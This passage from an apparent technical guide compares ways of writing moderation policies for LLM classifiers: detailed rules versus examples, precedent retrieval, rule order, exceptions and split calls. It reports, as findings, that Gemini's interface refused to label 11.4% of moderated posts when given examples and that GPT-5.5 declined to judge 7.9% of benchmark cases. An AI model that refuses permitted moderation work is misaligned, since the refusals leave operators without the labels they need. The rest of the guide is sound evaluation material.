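Two of the researchers independently labelled every post, and a third resolved the remaining disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.813.

The team divided Bluesky's policy into three parts: brief definitions of each label (242 words), reasons, taken from Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words), and detailed rules on what each label covers and what it doesn't (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the team assembled the detailed rules from other documents, mainly those of Hive, the company whose image classifier Bluesky uses. The models, which are general-purpose and accept both text and images, received the labels alone, the labels with reasons, the labels with detailed rules, or all three parts.

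With the labels alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Majumdar and colleagues report that the detailed rules raised F1 on random posts for every model, by up to 25%, and that flagging rates fell by roughly half. The reasons helped less consistently, and adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging. The extra text changed few individual decisions. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, gave 95% of random posts the same safe or unsafe label under all four prompts.

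The detailed rules exclude some cases that resemble violations. For example, crude language doesn't count as rude if the poster directs it at a situation instead of a person. This fits the advice to list allowed cases, although the experiment didn't test the exclusions separately. Another service may also see smaller gains, because the same team wrote the detailed rules and the annotators' codebook, and both exempt strong language that isn't aimed at anyone.

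### ModerationBench: past decisions as examples

In the second experiment, the team kept the short label definitions but replaced the reasons and detailed rules with 100 example posts. Ninety were posts that Bluesky had moderated, ten for each of nine labels, and the other ten were safe. The team tried three ways of choosing them:

- Random examples came from all the moderated posts with a given label.
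- Prototypical examples were the posts closest to the average of all posts with that label.
- Contextual examples were the posts with that label that most resembled the post under review.

The team measured resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Contextual examples did worst, though they might seem the most helpful. Across ten models, the rate of false alarms on random posts was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. False alarms for rudeness rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with contextual ones. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that the models were matching superficial words and images. The quota of ten examples per label probably made this worse, because the prompt for even a harmless post included the ten rude posts that most resembled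 it.

The examples had other weaknesses too. Violations made up 90% of them, compared with about 3% of random posts. The examples were also labeled with Bluesky's decisions, and the annotators considered about one in six of the moderated posts safe, so some examples probably contradicted the definitions in the same prompt.

Even prototypical examples made Gemma 4 too strict in some cases. It classified 27 of the moderated posts as safe under the full written policy but unsafe with examples. The annotators considered 22 of those posts safe, including one that said "You're going to hell".

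The best F1 on random posts was 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with examples, both from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. This difference is too small to mean anything. If 2.7% of 1,000 posts are unsafe, the subset contains only about 27 violations. The published recall figures actually fit 24, and on that assumption the scores translate into these counts:

| Model | Written policy: violations found | False alarms | F1 | Examples: violations found | False alarms | F1 |
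|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 22 | 0.52 | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

Gemini's results differ by only one false alarm. One more detection under the written policy would have raised its F1 from 0.60 to 0.63. The annotators initially disagreed on 31 random posts, more than the number of violations, so a few different rulings could reverse any close comparison.

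GPT-5.6 Terra's F1 score was about the same with and without examples, but with them it found seven more violations and raised 25 more false alarms. The comparison with Bluesky's own system is more reliable. That system scored 0.22, which corresponds to three violations found and no false alarms, so Gemini's lead doesn't depend on one or two posts.

Examples cost much more than written rules. These were the prices for labelling the whole benchmark:

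| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $26 | $17 |
| Full written policy | $41 | $63 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Prototypical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Contextual examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Gemma 4, which the team ran on its own hardware, slowed from about 49 posts a minute to about 10 with prototypical examples. Many of the examples contained images, which take a lot of computation to process. Contextual examples also change with every post, so the system can't reuse its work on the previous prompt. Explicit examples led Gemini's interface to refuse 11.4% of the moderated posts in the example experiments, compared with at most 0.7% with written policies. The knitting forum can still include four short text examples, which would add very little processing.

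### Which rules the models cited

After each decision on the moderated posts, the team asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported it. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% and Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, never cited 47.5%. This is not a good reason to delete the uncited rules, because the moderated posts came from nine categories of harm and gave the models little reason to cite the rules on copyright or spam.

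The citations are more useful for locating disagreements. When Gemma and Qwen gave a post the same label, they cited similar rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their citation frequencies. When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma cited the definition of rudeness more often and Qwen cited the exceptions more often. From this pattern, a policy author can tell that the policy needs a boundary example between the definition and the exceptions.

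The author may struggle to label that example. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements between Gemma and Qwen and chose the better decision in each case. Their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.813 for the annotation of the whole benchmark. On posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. The most informative examples come from disputed cases like these, so the policy's owners have to decide on a label themselves and can't expect to find one that everyone already accepts.

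### Llama Guard and Shieldstral on the same posts

Majumdar and colleagues also tested two specialised safety models. Llama Guard 4 has a built-in taxonomy, but operators can replace its categories in the prompt. On random posts, its F1 was 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's labels and detailed rules. Llama 4 Scout, the team's general-purpose baseline, scored 0.44. The new policy improved Llama Guard's score, but not enough to offset the effect of its specialised training.

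Shieldstral, which Mistral trained to accept new policies, did no better. It found 96% of the violations among random posts but flagged 34% of all the posts, for an F1 of 0.13. A general-purpose Mistral model scored 0.35.

The test put Shieldstral at a disadvantage in two ways. The team asked it ten questions about each post, one for each harm label, and counted the post as unsafe if any answer passed the default threshold. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of posts, and the errors were independent, ten questions would wrongly flag about a third of them. A higher threshold might have removed many of these false alarms. Shieldstral is also much smaller than the general-purpose Mistral models in the benchmark, with 3 billion parameters to their 24 billion. The result is a good reason to tune the threshold on ordinary posts before using Shieldstral, but it doesn't show that policy-reading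 classifiers in general moderate badly. The benchmark did not include gpt-oss-safeguard or CoPE.

### Precedents in place of a written policy

A service with many past decisions can go further and let them determine the label. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system of this kind from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. A model called NoteCap first turns each post into a structured summary, which includes suspicious phrases quoted word for word, the main claim and the topic. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of decided posts, and they vote:

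label = the label with the most votes among retrieved cases i where similarity(post, i) ≥ τ_i

Each case has its own threshold τ_i. A case whose meaning is only implicit gets a high threshold, so it votes only on very similar posts. If a post meets no case's threshold, it goes to a human. No language model reads the policy. When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them.

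Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts about relations between men and women, which 20 expert moderators sorted into four levels of risk. The case library came from 40,000 of these posts, and the test used another 5,000. The team then simulated a policy change by adding four exemptions, such as one for factual discussion of a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. These are the recall figures, averaged over the four risk levels:

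| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prompt without examples | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| Examples with outdated labels | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Class-RAG (a fine-tuned model with retrieved examples) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% |

With outdated examples, the score was 11 points lower but still higher than with no examples. Four fifths of the labels hadn't changed, so most of the old examples were probably still right. Outdated examples cause errors on exactly the posts the policy change was about, and an average score can hide this.

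CaseLaw's lead after the change is hard to interpret. Its library contained new labels for the affected cases, but Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether the policy prompts for the other methods contained the four exemptions. If the prompts left them out, those methods had no way to apply them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that precedents adapt better than an updated written policy.

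The system also needs a large library with balanced labels and few near-duplicates. Its average F1 across the risk levels was 83.8% with 40,000 cases and 64.0% with 1,000. F1 fell to 69.3% when the library still had 40,000 cases but the most common label appeared eight times as often as the least common, and to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates. Lu and colleagues call their framework training-free because a policy change requires no retraining, but they had already trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts.

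### Precedents alongside written rules

Mazzoni and Failla tested whether precedents help a model that also has the rules. They used two System One models, Jev and Laya, which read a text and a task description but return only a choice or a probability, without generating any text. On PluRule, a set of Reddit comments, the models had to name the community rule that a comment broke or answer that it broke none. On HateModerate, they did the same with the 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy. The precedents were the five most similar decided cases. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers:

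| Test | Model | Rules only | Rules and precedents | Precedents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PluRule, six largest communities | Jev | 52.7 | 65.1 | 72.5 |
| PluRule, full test set | Jev | 48.4 | 53.6 | 58.3 |
| HateModerate | Jev | 29.4 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| PluRule, six largest communities | Laya | 38.1 | 36.7 | 46.9 |
| PluRule, full test set | Laya | 35.8 | 37.1 | 47.3 |
| HateModerate | Laya | 6.2 | 15.5 | 22.6 |

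The models had a shorter list of answers in the last column's condition, so that column is weak evidence that written rules are harmful. They could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that one of the retrieved cases had violated. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50% on the full PluRule test set. On the violations in that set, Jev named the right rule 26.5% of the time using precedents alone and 43.9% of the time with the full rules and precedents. For comments that broke a self-promotion rule, the right rule appeared among the retrieved cases only 35.6% of the time, so a model restricted to precedents could not name the right rule for the rest.

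The fair comparison is between the two conditions with the full list of rules. Adding precedents raised Jev's score by between 5 and 22 points. Precedents made almost no difference to Laya on PluRule. They helped it on HateModerate, but it was still wrong there more than four times out of five. A policy author therefore can't assume that a model will use precedents well.

Mazzoni and Failla also tried a text version of ModerationBench, with machine-written descriptions in place of the images and no written policy. Using the most similar cases as precedents raised Jev's F1 from 73.2% to 79.1%, although the same kind of selection had hurt the models in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Mazzoni and Failla took the five nearest cases regardless of their labels. If a harmless post's neighbours are harmless, the model gets five safe examples instead of ten posts from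 every category of harm. Mazzoni and Failla's precedents also carried the annotators' labels instead of Bluesky's.

The text version may also have made retrieval unusually easy, because the precedents came from the benchmark itself, where every post in the safe subset comes from an organisation. For a university's announcement, the system will probably retrieve other announcements, all labelled safe. A service should test retrieval on its ordinary traffic before relying on a gain of this size.

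### When to replace, supplement or distil

Precedents can replace a written policy when a service has tens of thousands of consistent decisions, moderators who can relabel them, and a boundary that people recognise more easily than they can describe. Hostility between men and women on a large social network may be such a case. The knitting forum has far fewer decisions, and a seller punished because of how similar old posts were decided could reasonably ask what the rule was.

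For most policies, precedents work better as a supplement to the written rules. A few minimal pairs can stay in the prompt permanently. A service with a larger archive can also retrieve a few similar decisions for each post, if a test on its own model shows that this helps. It should still keep the full rules in the prompt, because a new kind of violation has no precedent, and leave out decisions made under an earlier version of the policy unless someone has checked their labels.

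Moderators should turn past decisions into a rule when they can state a reason that several of the decisions share. The policy change at Xiaohongshu altered 10,000 labels, but a written policy would need only four exemptions of a sentence or two each. None of these studies tested whether a rule drawn from cases works better than the cases. ModerationBench offers indirect support for using rules, since Gemini did about as well with the full written policy as with 100 examples, and using the policy cost roughly a third as much.

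Suppose the knitting forum's moderators review 30 replies from sellers and find that they have always allowed a seller to answer "Does anyone here sell bamboo needles?", although the definition of a requested promotion mentions only members who asked where to get an item. They add "or whether anyone sells it" to the definition and keep one of the replies as an example, paired with a similar reply that still breaks the rule. They then check the labels of the other examples against the new wording. They also keep all the example posts out of the golden set so that the model isn't tested on posts whose labels it was given.

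## Policy length, rule order and exceptions

Every repair so far has made the knitting forum's prompt longer. The moderators have added definitions, example posts and a clause for members who ask whether anyone sells an item. How much harder the prompt becomes to apply depends on what they add:

| Addition | Words | Rules | Dependencies between rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence on why the forum limits advertising | more | same | same |
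| A ban on posting whole patterns from books | more | more | same |
| Permission to advertise in one particular thread | more | more | more |

The sentence of explanation doesn't change the decision the model has to make. The ban on copied patterns adds a decision, but the model can make it without applying the self-promotion rule. The permission to advertise changes what the self-promotion rule means, so the model has to apply the two together. Published tests usually increase the number of words, rules and dependencies at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which of them an author should cut.

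### OpenAI's length guidance

Language models read text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's user guide puts the best length for a gpt-oss-safeguard policy at 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 words, and describes the output as still reasonable for policies of around 10,000 tokens. If a long policy covers several categories, the guide recommends compressing each category to between 300 and 600 tokens, including its definitions and one or two examples of each label.

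The guide attributes the 400–600 token range to "early testing" but doesn't describe the policies OpenAI tested or report accuracy at each length. The longer policies may also have had more rules. OpenAI's sample policy on dangerous activities is more than 800 words long, about twice the recommended maximum in tokens. The range is a reasonable target for a first draft, but meeting it isn't a good reason to delete a definition that settles real cases.

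Extra detail can also help, as the detailed rules did on ModerationBench. That experiment tested general-purpose models, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's advice about its own classifier. The rules helped more consistently than the reasons behind them, which suggests that an author who has to shorten a policy should cut the reasons first.

### Several policies in one prompt

A service with policies on spam, harassment and self-harm can put all three in one prompt and ask for a label under each. OpenAI's guide warns that additional policies cause small but meaningful losses of accuracy, again without figures. A test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives some idea of how hard the task is. Each model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the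 golden set under every policy:

| Model | Items with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general-purpose) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (general-purpose) | 32.1% |

A score of 46.3% sounds like a model that is wrong more often than right, but this kind of scoring compounds small errors. Suppose that the prompt contains ten policies, and that the model labels an item correctly under each one 92.6% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten labels are right is:

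0.926^10 ≈ 0.46

OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so ten is only an illustration. With five policies, the same score would imply about 86% accuracy per label, and with twenty, about 96%. Errors tend to cluster on difficult items, and if they do here, the accuracy per label would be lower than these figures. Compounding also makes the gaps between models look larger. If the ten labels are independent, Safety Reasoner's six-point lead over gpt-oss-safeguard-120b comes from a difference of about one point per label.

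The test doesn't show how much accuracy the model loses by reading the policies together, because OpenAI published no scores for the same policies one at a time. The 120b model reached an F1 of 79.3% on ToxicChat, a public set of chatbot queries, with a short handwritten prompt, but the two scores aren't comparable because ToxicChat has different content and F1 is a different measure. A service can measure the difference on its own golden set by running it with the policies together and then with each policy alone.

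### Long rule lists and the position of a rule

DynaBench, a test set released with the DynaGuard classifier, gives the model a list of rules with every example. The lists average 13.8 rules, and the longest has 91. Zhang and colleagues object that many of these rules, such as "Never use emojis", are closer to general instructions than to safety rules. The lists are still a fair test of whether a model can find the one relevant rule among many.

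When the rules are independent, their order shouldn't affect the verdict. The team behind *LPG* checked this by rearranging the rules in another set of policies, GuardSet-X, and recording how often the verdict on the same item stayed the same:

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rearranged | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
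| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard, the only model in the table trained to read custom policies, lost the most accuracy. Written reasoning made Qwen's verdicts more stable, but about one in ten still depended on the order.

In a second test, the team deleted only the rules that an item violated. The correct verdict was then "safe", because no remaining rule prohibited the content. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" for 64% of these items, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning. DynaGuard-8B did so for only 36%, which suggests that it was relying on its prior.

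The obvious remedy is to vary the rule lists during training. *LPG* trained its model without ever repeating a list. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and deleted rules, the model's accuracy was 72.2%, barely ahead of DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%. Its lead over Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning, was larger. Qwen3-4B scored 65.0% and took about seven seconds per item, while LPG took less than one.

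Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained their classifier, which has the same name as Capital One's AdaGuard, on policies of 1 to 100 rules. They reordered and renumbered the rules and added relevant ones that the content didn't violate. Their 4-billion-parameter model reached 89.3% accuracy on their own test set but 71.8% on the original DynaBench, where DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1%. These results don't show that training on shuffled rules makes a classifier reliable on someone else's long list. If a policy's rules are meant to be independent, its author can shuffle them, rerun the golden set and see which labels change.

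### An exception to the forum's rule

Suppose the knitting forum opens a monthly marketplace thread where members may advertise. The self-promotion rule now needs an exception rule, which cancels a violation found under another rule. The moderators also want advertisements in that thread to state a price. This is a conditional rule, because it adds a requirement only when a stated condition holds. They keep the existing definitions and write:

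```
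## DEFINITIONS (addition)
A **marketplace thread** is a thread whose title begins with
"Marketplace". Use the THREAD TITLE field, not the post's text.

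## RULES
R1. A post must not contain **self-promotion**.
R2. Exception to R1 only: R1 does not apply in a **marketplace
thread**.
R3. **Self-promotion** in a **marketplace thread** must state a
price.

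## HOW TO DECIDE
1. If the post contains no **self-promotion**, return 0.
2. If it does, and the thread is not a **marketplace thread**,
return 1.
3. If it does, and the thread is a **marketplace thread**, return
0 if the post states a price and 1 if it does not.
```

The forum's software has to send the thread title in a separate field. Otherwise the model's input doesn't show where the post appeared, and a seller could claim the exception by typing "Marketplace" at the top of her post.

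The label for post A, the unprompted discount, now depends on where the member posts it and what it says:

| Version of post A | Thread | R1 | R2 | R3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everything at Purl Lane is 20% off." | General chat | violated | does not apply | does not apply | 1 |
| "Everything at Purl Lane is 20% off." | Marketplace | cancelled | applies | violated | 1 |
| "Sock wool at Purl Lane is 20% off, now $12." | Marketplace | cancelled | applies | satisfied | 0 |
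| "I know this isn't the marketplace thread, but Purl Lane has 20% off." | General chat | violated | does not apply | does not apply | 1 |

The second row may surprise the moderators. A percentage discount isn't a price, so a shop-wide sale breaks R3 even in the thread they opened for advertisements. If they want to allow it, they can change R3 to say "a price or a discount". The last row tests whether the model wrongly applies the exception just because the post mentions the marketplace.

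Without the words "to R1 only", a model could read the marketplace thread as exempt from the forum's other rules, such as one against insults.

### SafePyramid's three kinds of policy

SafePyramid, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests models on exceptions and conditions. It has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot in ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. The model has to name exactly the rules that the chatbot violated.

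| Kind of policy | Average rules | Average violations | Average input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules, each judged on its own | 16.1 | 5.5 | 1,600 tokens |
| The same rules plus exception and conditional rules | 28.7 | 6.3 | 2,800 tokens |
| A similar structure rewritten in a fictional framework | 33.0 | 6.8 | 4,300 tokens |

About half of the single rules are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but not anything the chatbot did. The fictional frameworks define invented terms, such as "Contested Standing" for a conversation where the user claims an exemption nobody has checked. A model can't know these terms from training, so it has to learn them from the policy.

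In one of the privacy conversations, the founder of a startup asks how to store voice recordings from a smart home device without asking for consent each time. These are three of the single rules and the rules that modify them:

| Single rule | Verdict on its own | Modifying rule | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: no anonymisation methods as a way around consent | violated | 19: cancels rule 12 if the conversation names a strict privacy law before the user asks about anonymisation, but the chatbot must warn that the methods may not replace consent | The chatbot gave the warning, so neither rule is violated |
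| 17: no steps for collecting voice data without prompting users | violated | 18: cancels rule 17 if the data will involve children and the chatbot acknowledges this, but the chatbot must describe a way to verify parental consent | The chatbot didn't, so rule 18 is violated instead |
| 7: no storage code without advice to consult a professional | not violated | 24: if the user mentions a tight deadline and asks for code, the chatbot must also warn of legal penalties | The chatbot didn't, so rule 7 is violated |

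Under the single rules, the chatbot violated rules 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17. With the modifying rules added, the correct answer is 4, 7, 8, 9, 13, 18 and 20. Only 4, 8 and 9 appear in both lists.

A chatbot that fails an exception's substitute requirement violates the exception, while one that fails a conditional rule violates the original rule. A model can therefore identify exactly what the chatbot did wrong but still fail the whole case by reporting the wrong number. The forum's prompt avoids this problem because the model only has to output a 0 or a 1.

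### What the SafePyramid scores measure

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score on a measure that also credits near misses. It found the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases with single rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with fictional frameworks. These figures exclude the 7.9% of cases it refused to judge.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% as evidence that dependencies are difficult. But the policies also grew from about 16 rules to about 29, and every extra rule is another chance to be wrong. If a model judged all rules independently and equally well, the longer list alone would lower its score to:

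expected score = (score on single rules)^(28.7 / 16.1)

Comparing this figure with the actual score gives a rough idea of how much the dependencies add:

| Model | Single rules | Expected with the longer list | Actual with exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 33% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 38% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 20% | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 32% | 19.3% |
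| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 18% | 2.0% |

The number of rules could account for all of GPT-5.5's fall, but only a little over half of gpt-oss-safeguard's. This check is rough because the added rules may be easier or harder than the original ones. Exceptions that obviously don't apply are easy to judge, so a policy full of them could hide a model's trouble with the few that do apply. The error analysis supports this possibility, since exception rules became the largest source of errors for most models once policies included them.

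Policy authors can learn from these errors. With single rules, models matched keywords without checking who had said what, for example by treating a claim the chatbot had only reported as one it endorsed. With exceptions, they often relied on one phrase that resembled the exception's condition and missed other details showing that it didn't apply. The last version of post A, which mentions the marketplace but is posted outside it, tests for this mistake.

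The benchmark also has weaknesses. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and a majority vote among three models decided the labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the results, but nobody has measured how well trained people would do on the full task. Some labels are debatable. For example, Rule 20 requires the chatbot to warn that a boss's claim to have authorisation needs independent legal verification. The chatbot replied that "Authority claims like that need verification", but the official answer counts this as a violation. Label errors also compound. If only 1% of the rule labels were wrong, and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of the answers for policies with exceptions would contain at least one error.

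Stronger models have come out since June 2026 and may score higher, so the results are a better guide to which kinds of policy are hard than to how often a current model will fail.

### Judging one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also gave some models one target rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy relevant to it, and combined the yes/no answers into a set. These are the percentages of exactly right sets:

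| Model | Method | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | rule by rule | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | rule by rule | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | rule by rule | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |

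The change from 2.0% to 42.3% is the most useful result in the benchmark for anyone writing a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. The 120b model can often apply an exception when it appears next to the rule it modifies, but the model almost never gets a whole policy right when it has to match exceptions to rules itself in a list of 29 rules. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a more structured policy context improves results.

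In the sample policy, the exception to rule 3 doesn't appear until rule 20. An author can easily improve on this by writing each exception directly below its rule and naming the rule it modifies, as the forum did with R1 and R2. The test changed the number of calls as well as the arrangement of the rules, so it doesn't show how much regrouping would help within a single prompt.

GPT-5.5 gained from the rule-by-rule method only where rules depended on each other, and it lost six points on single rules. Neither method worked well on fictional frameworks, which is a reason for authors to avoid inventing terms when ordinary words would do.

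More computation helped with the same kinds of task. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting made little difference on single rules, but it added 5.5 points with exceptions and 14.5 with fictional frameworks on the measure that credits near misses. Claude Code is an agent program that lets a model work through a task in steps and check its progress. On a sample of 900 cases, running Claude Opus 4.7 inside it raised the model's exact score from 33.3% to 41.1% with exceptions but hardly changed it on single rules.

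Capital One found that high reasoning effort lowered gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's score, but it tested mostly on standard safety datasets, so the result may not hold for policies whose rules interact.

### Ordering categories as successive filters

Many policies sort content into several categories instead of returning a 0 or a 1, and the order of the categories can then affect the label. Willner and Chakrabarti compare the categories to a series of sieves. The model tests a post against each category in turn, and a post that fits one doesn't reach the next. They draw three pieces of advice from this:

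- Put the most common categories first, which often means starting with what the policy allows.
- Move a category up if missing it would be especially costly.
- Put a narrow category before a wider one that contains it. Child sexual abuse material, for instance, should come before sexual content in general.

Putting the most common categories first can conflict with putting the most serious ones first. On a knitting forum, harmless chat is common, while attempts to steal members' passwords are rare but serious. If a loosely defined "ordinary conversation" category comes first, the classifier may put a friendly message asking for a password there and never reach the password category. The moderators could put the password category first, or define ordinary conversation to exclude requests for passwords. The second option is safer because it works whatever order the categories are in.

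Willner and Chakrabarti report that other orders tended to give worse results, but they give no figures and were writing about the general-purpose models of early 2024. Policy authors shouldn't rely on the order of headings to show which category takes priority. OpenAI's guide recommends stating which policy takes precedence when two conflict, and which violation is dominant when a post contains several.

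An author can choose between several rules of precedence, and they don't always give the same label. "Stop at the first match" makes the order decisive. "Choose the most severe match" makes the order irrelevant but can defeat an exception. Willner and Chakrabarti's sample hate speech policy shows how. It tells the model to stop if the text isn't hateful and otherwise to choose the most severe category that applies:

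| Category | Content | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| HS1 | Planning crimes against a protected group | most severe |
| HS2 | Celebrating harm to a protected group, or treating its members as less than human | middle |
| HS3 | Hateful language inside a passage that isn't hateful as a whole | least severe |

Suppose a news article quotes a politician who called immigrants vermin. The article fits HS3, but the quoted sentence also fits HS2. A model that judges the quotation by itself will find two matches and choose HS2 because it is more severe, so the article gets the same label as the politician's speech. If context should count, the policy needs a rule that HS3 takes priority over HS1 and HS2 whenever the passage only reports or discusses the hateful language.

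### A misplaced exclusion

The same sample policy contains a mistake that is easy to make in a long document. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend listing what each category excludes before what it includes, since most content won't belong to any given category. Under HS1, each kind of crime should appear in both lists, as an exclusion when the target isn't a protected group and as an inclusion when it is. In shortened form, the lists read:

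```
HS1 does not include:
- violence against non-protected targets
- expulsion or discrimination against non-protected targets
- theft or damage against non-protected targets

HS1 includes:
- violence against protected targets
- expulsion or discrimination against protected targets
- theft or damage against protected targets
- genocide against protected targets
- genocide against non-protected targets is not HS1
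```

The last line belongs in the first list because it is an instruction not to apply HS1, but it appears under a heading with the opposite instruction. A model that reads the whole sentence will probably get it right, while one that relies on the heading may not. Willner and Chakrabarti published no test of this line, so its effect is unknown.

The mistake is hard to spot because the original entries are long and nearly identical. An author can catch such errors by putting inclusions and exclusions side by side in a table with one row per kind of conduct. The genocide row would have an empty cell under "does not include". Shorter entries would also help, since almost every item in the sample needlessly repeats the category's full name and an instruction about the label.

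### One prompt, several calls or a list of questions

A service whose policy has outgrown a single prompt can send each policy in a separate call, or break the policies down into questions and let ordinary software combine the answers. Splitting means sending the content many times. Suppose there are ten policies of 500 tokens each, or thirty questions of 100 tokens each:

| Method | Calls | Input for a 200-token post | Input for a 10,000-token conversation |
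|---|---|---|---|
| All policies in one prompt | 1 | 5,200 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
| One call per policy | 10 | 7,000 tokens | 105,000 tokens |
| One call per question | 30 | 9,000 tokens | 303,000 tokens |

Making one call per policy adds a modest amount of input for short posts, but for long conversations it uses seven times as much input as a single prompt. Each call also produces its own reasoning. In Capital One's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 199 output tokens per call on low effort. At that rate, ten calls would generate about 2,000 tokens and thirty about 6,000. The calls can run at the same time, so the user doesn't necessarily wait longer, but the service still pays for the computation.

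A service can reduce the bill by filtering content first, as OpenAI does for Safety Reasoner. If it checks each policy in a separate call, it can also skip policies that don't apply, such as the sexual content policy for a post with no sexual content. The filter must catch nearly every violation, because the larger model can't catch violations in posts it never receives.

Capital One's AdaGuard takes a middle course, since it judges all the policies in one call but can limit its reasoning to the hard ones. On custom policies held out of training, Kazemi Rad and colleagues recorded these averages for each input:

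| Reasoning | F1 | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.6% | 116 | 2.6 seconds |
| For hard policies only | 88.2% | 669 | 7.5 seconds |
| For every policy | 88.2% | 1,069 | 11.6 seconds |

Selective reasoning performed as well as full reasoning and took about two thirds as long, averaged over all the tests. But either kind of reasoning improved the model's score by only 1.6 points, so a service with a tight time limit might reasonably do without it. The test policies came from the same process as the training policies, so results on a service's own policies may differ.

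Breaking a policy down into questions predates the current classifiers. Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering*, turned each theme of a policy into a yes/no question and used decision logic to combine the answers. They reported higher recall at 95% precision on two private datasets, one of hate speech and the other of commercial spam. For the knitting forum, the questions could be:

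1. Does the post contain a promotion?
2. Does it directly answer a member who asked where to get that kind of item, or whether anyone sells it?
3. Does it state a price?

The forum's software already knows whether the post is in a marketplace thread, so it can work out the label without asking the model:

violation = promotion AND NOT requested AND (NOT marketplace OR NOT price)

The software always applies the exception as written, and when a label is wrong, the moderators can see which answer caused it. But if the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three answers will be right only 86% of the time. Not every error changes the label, since a post without a promotion gets a 0 whatever the other answers are. The method also requires questions with clear answers, and a policy based on the overall tone of a post may not break down into such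 questions.

If the rules are split across separate calls, a call that contains R1 but not R2 will flag every advertisement in the marketplace thread. A rule and its exceptions therefore have to stay in the same call unless software applies the exceptions afterwards. The service also has to decide what happens when calls disagree and watch for false alarms, which add up if any one of ten calls can flag a post.

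The forum has three rules and short posts, so a single prompt is enough. It can still partly split the policy by having its software choose between two versions of the prompt, one for marketplace threads and one for everywhere else. The general version contains only R1 and the marketplace version contains only R3, so neither needs an exception and the model never has to work out which of the two applies.

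## Labels, rule citations and explanations

The knitting forum's classifier returns a 0 or a 1, which is enough for software that only has to hide a post or leave it up. If the moderators want to tell a seller which rule she broke, or look at the worst posts first, the model has to return more than that. Each format supports different actions and can hide a different error:

| Output | Example | What the forum can do with it | What it can hide |
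|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | 1 | hide the post or leave it up | a right verdict reached under the wrong rule |
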